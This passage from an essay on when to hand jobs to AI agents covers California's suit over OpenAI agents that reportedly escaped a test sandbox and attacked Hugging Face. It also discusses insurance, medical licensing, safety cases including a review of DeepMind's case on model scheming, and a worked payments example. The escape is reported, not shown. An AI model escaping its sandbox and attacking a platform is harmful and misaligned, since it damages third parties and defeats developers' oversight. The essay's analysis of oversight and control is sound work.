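California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, asks a court to decide how far a developer must answer for agents that escape its control. It centres on an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents should have been confined to a test environment, and OpenAI says it learned they had escaped only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

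In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Critics make the same reply to Matthias, that the company is responsible for its own decision even if it could not predict what each agent would do. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

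In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the technical reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. If other labs have the same problem, that may affect what a court considers reasonable care, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took such care. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

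The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every customer whom OpenAI misled would make the total much larger. The state's other requests, for orders to change how OpenAI works and for the profits from the alleged violations, are likely to matter more. In a separate suit over harm from ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which would make the deterrent more like the one an individual clerk faces.

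### What insurance pays for and what it shows

An insurer can compensate victims when the deployer cannot afford to. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. But malpractice insurance normally pays only when someone is legally liable, and courts have not settled what standard of care an AI system has to meet. As long as a physician approves every renewal, an injured patient may also have a claim against the physician. The policy will matter more once renewals reach the pharmacy before a physician reviews them.

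Insurance is also a kind of evidence, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the agent. Suppose an insurer charges $30,000 a year for $1 million of cover and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims. Its expected claims on this policy are $18,000 a year, which corresponds to a 1.8% yearly chance of a full claim. The insurer has no stake in the sale of the agent. But its estimate covers only losses up to the policy limit, so it gives no information about how likely a $50 million loss is.

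Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of policy. A company's insurance could therefore cover a clerk's mistake but not the same mistake by the agent that replaced the clerk.

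Insurers may exclude agents' mistakes even when the agents do good work, because they have few past claims to learn from and worry about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If every customer uses the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average yearly payout is the same, but a small insurer would not survive a $1 billion loss.

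Insurers can reduce their uncertainty by requiring customers to meet a standard before covering them, much as fire insurers have long insisted on sprinklers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for agents, has published a standard called AIUC-1, which combines an outside audit with repeated technical tests of qualities such as security and reliability. A certificate shows that the agent passed those tests, but an employer still has to find out whether the tests resemble the job. Full insurance can also make a deployer careless, so it is better for the deployer to pay the first part of every loss.

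### Licensing medical AI as a practitioner

Some proposals would treat a medical agent more like a doctor than a device. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the federal drug regulator has approved or cleared it. In JAMA Internal Medicine that year, Eric Bressman and colleagues raised the broader question of whether to license AI as a medical practitioner.

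A licence could specify which patients and conditions the agent may handle, require a supervised period before it works alone, and expire unless the agent passes further reviews. A board could also suspend the licence after a serious error without waiting for a lawsuit. Utah's pilots already work somewhat like this, with a limited list of drugs and supervision that decreases in phases. Device regulators, by contrast, usually assess a product for a stated use, which suits software that looks for fractures better than an agent that deals with whatever a patient brings up.

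The comparison with doctors fails in several ways. Licensing assumes that a person has ordinary skills the examination doesn't test and will change only slowly, and neither is safe to assume of an agent. A suspended doctor's patients can also usually go to another doctor, whereas suspending a model that treats 100,000 people would leave all of them without a practitioner at once, and the board may hesitate for that reason. The board would therefore need a plan for their care before granting the licence.

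A licence might also weaken accountability if it let the maker and the hospital present the agent as an independent professional. Any licence should therefore name a company that pays for the agent's errors, and a board should be able to fine that company or restrict its other products. Under those conditions, licensing looks useful for agents that do a broad range of clinical work, but existing device rules are probably enough for a tool with one narrow function.

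### Roles that should stay with people

Some roles may need to stay with people however competent the agent is, even if a company pays for every mistake and explains it. Leaders of AI companies argued about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake.

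Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought more AI agency in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rivals of repeating "slogans like 'human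 control and agency'" without doing anything different in their products.

The three men's public statements are similar on the narrow question of who should govern. Amodei had also said earlier that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many public roles involve both. An official who decides an asylum claim completes a task from beginning to end and also uses the state's power over somebody's life.

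A trial can show whether a company's agent paid the right supplier, but not whether a town council was right to fund a library instead of a road, because there is no correct answer to compare the council's decision with. The decision has authority because residents elected the council and can vote it out. An agent could draft a better budget than any councillor and still lack that authority. Similarly, many people think someone facing prison is owed a judgement by another person, who can hear them out and has to defend the sentence.

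Keeping people in these roles can cause harm. If an agent would wrongly reject fewer asylum claims than officials do, some applicants will suffer because a person decided. That is a good reason to have the agent check officials' decisions for errors. It is a weaker reason to let the agent decide alone, because checking provides much of the benefit while keeping a decision-maker whom the applicant can question and the public can remove.

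A role can also stay with a person in name only. If councillors receive an agent's 900-page budget the night before the vote, they have the authority to reject it but not the time or information to judge whether they should.

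## Putting the evidence together in one decision

Most roles don't raise the question of legitimacy that deciding asylum claims does, so whether to hand them over depends mainly on evidence. A company may have results from a benchmark, a shadow deployment, a staged rollout and a period of probation. It can't average them, because each measures something different.

| | Benchmark | Shadow deployment | Staged rollout | Probation |
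|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cases | Those the test's builder chose | Whatever work arrives | The share or kinds of work the company releases | Everything the post brings |
| Are consequences visible? | No | Only those of the person's decisions | Yes, for the agent's share | Yes, including some slow ones |
| Does it test reviewers? | Only if they take part | No | Yes, with planted errors or second reviews | Yes, if those checks continue |
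| Cost of a failure | None | None | Real, but within the stage's limits | Real, across the whole job |
| Examples of size | 240 projects (Remote Labor Index), 1,320 tasks (GDPval) | 884 notes over three months (Boston) | 250 patients, then 1,000 (Utah's first plan) | About a month (Anthropic's shop) |
| What stays unknown | Cases nobody thought to include | What would have followed the agent's own actions | Work the company has not yet released | Errors too rare for the period |

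The sizes in the table are examples because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out, there is no accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough.

### Safety cases

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The method developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

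*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The writer defines "adequately safe" and "routine use", then makes a sub-claim for each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection). The writer keeps dividing the claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

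The writer also has to look for doubts and answer them. Some doubts are evidence that a claim is false, as when an agent that is claimed to stop forgeries pays a forged invoice. Others break the link between the evidence and the claim, as when somebody discovers that the test forgeries were much cruder than real ones. A company can easily miss this second kind because every test result still looks good.

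*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. It illustrates four kinds of argument with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is secure (deference).

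A company can't argue that its payments agent is unable to send money, since that is the agent's job. Trials mostly support the argument that the agent is trustworthy, while spending limits support the argument that the company can control it.

Makers of driverless vehicles may soon have to write safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules built around safety cases. The rules also require manufacturers to let auditors examine how they manage safety and to keep monitoring their vehicles on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two legal texts will not count as adopted until early 2027 at the earliest, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

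In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Over 12 weeks, team members played the company's experts and its decision-maker. In their top claim, they set the acceptable chance of unacceptable harm at one in 10,000 over three months.

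The team hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model, but that case relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The team also listed 18 doubts about its own safety case. One was that the agent might act faster than anyone could stop it, and another was that nobody had derived the one-in-10,000 figure from anything.

In response, the team added controls and narrowed the decision. It first considered general use of the model across the company, then only a coding agent for product development, and finally proposed to pay for more controls and evidence before deciding. The company was imaginary, and a real one with deadlines and impatient customers might have resisted this. Still, the exercise shows that writing a safety case can change a decision as well as document it.

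### Arguing for a decision already made

A safety case can also make a bad decision look careful. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech about his inquiry into the loss, Haddon-Cave (2013) said the aircraft's recent safety case had missed obvious risks. People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years, despite a history of fuel leaks.

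The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections to safety cases but find this one credible. The objection applies strongly to handovers, because the manager who writes the case may already have promised the savings.

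Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They also recommend that at least as much expert effort go into the risk case as into the safety case. The decision-maker then reads both, as a judge hears both sides in a trial.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review of the Google DeepMind case, on which six reviewers spent about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, partly because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people.

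The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight and cause enormous damage without any stealth, though they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

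The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, which would call for less rigour. Few companies would spend four person-months reviewing an invoice agent, but most could pay an outside accountant for a few days to argue against the handover.

The decision-maker also has to understand the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether that person can explain it, challenge it and predict what would happen if something changed. They designed such tests but have not yet tried them.

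### An invented example: approving supplier payments

In this invented case, a clerk approves 4,000 supplier payments a month and gets 2% of them wrong. About once in 20,000 payments, or every five months, the clerk also approves a fraud large enough to ruin the company. The company has survived only because its bank recalled the money each time. One payment request in 1,000 is a serious forgery, so the clerk misses 5% of these forgeries.

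The company first tests an agent on 200 ordinary invoices and 100 forgeries. The agent gets three ordinary invoices wrong, an error rate of 1.5%, although the true rate could be as high as 3.8%. It pays one forgery. At that rate, it would approve a serious fraud once in 100,000 payments, although the true rate could be as high as about once in 21,000. The agent already seems better than the clerk, but only if the test forgeries are as convincing as real ones.

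Two months in shadow add 8,000 real payments to the evidence. The agent and the clerk disagree on 256 of them, and an outside accountant finds the agent right in 136 and the clerk right in 120. The agent is therefore 0.2 percentage points more accurate, and the lower confidence bound on that difference is −0.13 points. The company had decided beforehand to accept an agent up to half a point less accurate than the clerk, so the agent meets the standard for ordinary errors. Its 96.8% agreement rate with the clerk would not have been enough to decide this, because it doesn't show which of them was right when they disagreed.

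The shadow deployment provides much less evidence about fraud. The 8,000 payment requests include about eight serious forgeries, and the agent would have stopped them all. An agent that misses 30% of forgeries would still have a 6% chance of stopping all eight.

The staged rollout takes three months. In the first month, the clerk approves every payment before it leaves the bank. The company plants 50 errors among the agent's proposed payments, and the clerk misses 15, so the company can't rely on the clerk to catch every error. For the next two months, the agent pays invoices of up to $2,000 by itself, and the clerk still approves the larger ones.

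During six months of probation, the agent handles the whole job, while the clerk still approves large payments. The company checks the agent's work daily, analyses the results with a sequential test, and estimates its ordinary error rate at 1.9%. Colleagues also spend 30 hours a month answering the agent's questions, which the shadow deployment could not reveal. The agent has not proposed paying a serious fraud since the shadow deployment began.

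### What counting can't settle

By the rule of three, the company needs 60,000 payments without a serious fraud to rule out a rate worse than the clerk's. Processing that many takes 15 months, and the company has only 11 months of live cases after probation.

| End of | Live cases so far | Highest fraud rate still compatible with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment (month 2) | 8,000 | One in 2,700 |
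| Staged rollout (month 5) | 20,000 | One in 6,700 |
| Probation (month 11) | 44,000 | One in 14,700 |
| Four more months (month 15) | 60,000 | One in 20,000 |

Waiting another four months would not help much, because the test would reject most good agents. An agent that approves serious frauds as often as the clerk does has only a 5% chance of getting through 60,000 payments without approving one. To have an 80% chance, an agent would need to approve them about one-thirteenth as often as the clerk.

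Fraudsters also can't start adapting to the agent until it sends money. During the shadow deployment, they could learn only what fooled the clerk.

If fraudsters tripled their attempts to 12 a month and found a kind of invoice that fools the agent 10% of the time, the agent would approve 1.2 serious frauds a month, or one in about 3,300 payments. That is six times the clerk's rate. Fraudsters can adapt to a clerk too, but they have had years to do so, and the clerk's record already includes the results.

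### The decision the evidence supports

The company can't show that the agent is safe with large payments, so the clerk keeps those, along with new suppliers and every change of bank details. The agent may pay existing suppliers up to $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 per supplier per day. This gives the agent about three-quarters of the work.

Under these limits, 1.2 successful frauds a month would cost at most $2,400, so the company no longer has to know the exact fraud rate. Zhu and Cai call this approach "justified delegation", which means widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that its authority has limits and that people can detect failures and recover from them.

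The company's top claim is that, for the next six months, the agent can make these payments about as accurately as the clerk and without risking a ruinous loss. The manager who proposed the handover writes the sub-claims, and the outside accountant raises doubts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is at most half a point less accurate than the clerk | The shadow deployment and the checks during probation | Suppliers may change their invoices | The clerk keeps a random tenth of suppliers for comparison |
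| No supplier can receive more than $10,000 a day without review | Testers failed to exceed the limit in a copy of the payment system | Somebody may raise the limit | Two directors must approve any change, and the agent can't reach the setting |
| The company would notice repeated small frauds | Staff compare payments with suppliers' statements | A fake supplier would send matching statements | Buyers confirm a random sample of deliveries |
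| The clerk can take the work back | The clerk does the whole job for one day each quarter | The clerk may leave | A colleague learns the job too |

Like a passed probation, this safety case no longer applies if the company changes the agent's model or tools. But according to *READY or Not*, the company can recalculate from saved results if it changes only its reliability target, and can rescore old runs that recorded enough detail if it changes how it scores the work.

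### When mistakes are cheap to undo

A much shorter trial is enough when mistakes cost little. Suppose the clerk also forwards 3,000 emails a month, which takes $600 of working time, and sends 3% of them to the wrong department. Each mistake costs about $1, because whoever receives the email passes it on.

An agent that misdirected 23% of the emails would make 600 more mistakes a month than the clerk, which would cancel out the saving (ignoring the cost of running the agent). The trial therefore only has to show that the agent's error rate is below 23%. It can do this with 50 random emails, which is less than half a day's work. Six or fewer misdirected emails would be enough at the usual 95% confidence level, and an agent with a 5% error rate would almost always pass.

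Running the agent in shadow mode for two months would cost the company $1,200 in lost savings and could hardly change its decision. The company would do better to start using the agent and count how often people have to forward emails.

This works only if somebody notices each mistake before it causes harm. Leaving an email about a legal deadline in the wrong inbox for two weeks can be very expensive. The company should have a person look at any email that mentions a deadline, a lawyer or an injury, and use the short trial for the rest.

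### When nobody can reliably score the work

Judging research is a much harder role to hand over. Suppose an officer at a charitable foundation picks 20 of 200 research proposals to fund each year, and the foundation is considering an agent for the job.

Software testers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. An accountant can usually tell whether an invoice is correct by checking the documents, but good experts may disagree about a research proposal, and the results may not settle the matter for ten years.

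A benchmark built from the officer's past choices would reward an agent for copying even the bad ones. In a shadow deployment, the foundation could see where the agent and the officer disagreed but not who was right, and would never learn what the unfunded projects would have found. In a staged rollout, the officer might approve the agent's choices because its arguments were persuasive, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. Planting errors to test the officer's review would not help, since few choices are certainly wrong.

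Probation would end long before the results arrived, and even with the results, luck would make it hard to tell good judgement from mediocre judgement. Suppose 5% of the projects a good judge picks lead to an important discovery, compared with 4% for a mediocre one. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, the foundation would need the results of about 5,300 projects chosen by each. At 20 projects a year, that would take more than 260 years.

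In principle, the foundation could use what Clymer and colleagues call a deference argument and rely on an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as a person's. But somebody would have to score the adviser's judgements to show that it is that good, which is the original problem.

Even if the foundation has no proof that its officer chooses well either, that isn't evidence that the agent would choose better. Replacing many officers with one model is also risky, because an unusual idea that one officer rejects may appeal to an officer at another foundation. If every foundation used the same agent, all of them might reject the idea.

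The foundation can still hand over the parts of the job whose results it can score, such as checking budgets, finding errors in calculations and confirming that cited papers exist. It can also test whether the agent gives a proposal the same mark when only the applicant's name changes. An agent that fails this test is unfit to rank proposals, but passing proves little about its judgement, since an agent that ranked proposals by length would also pass. The officer should therefore keep choosing the projects, preferably before seeing how the agent ranked them.
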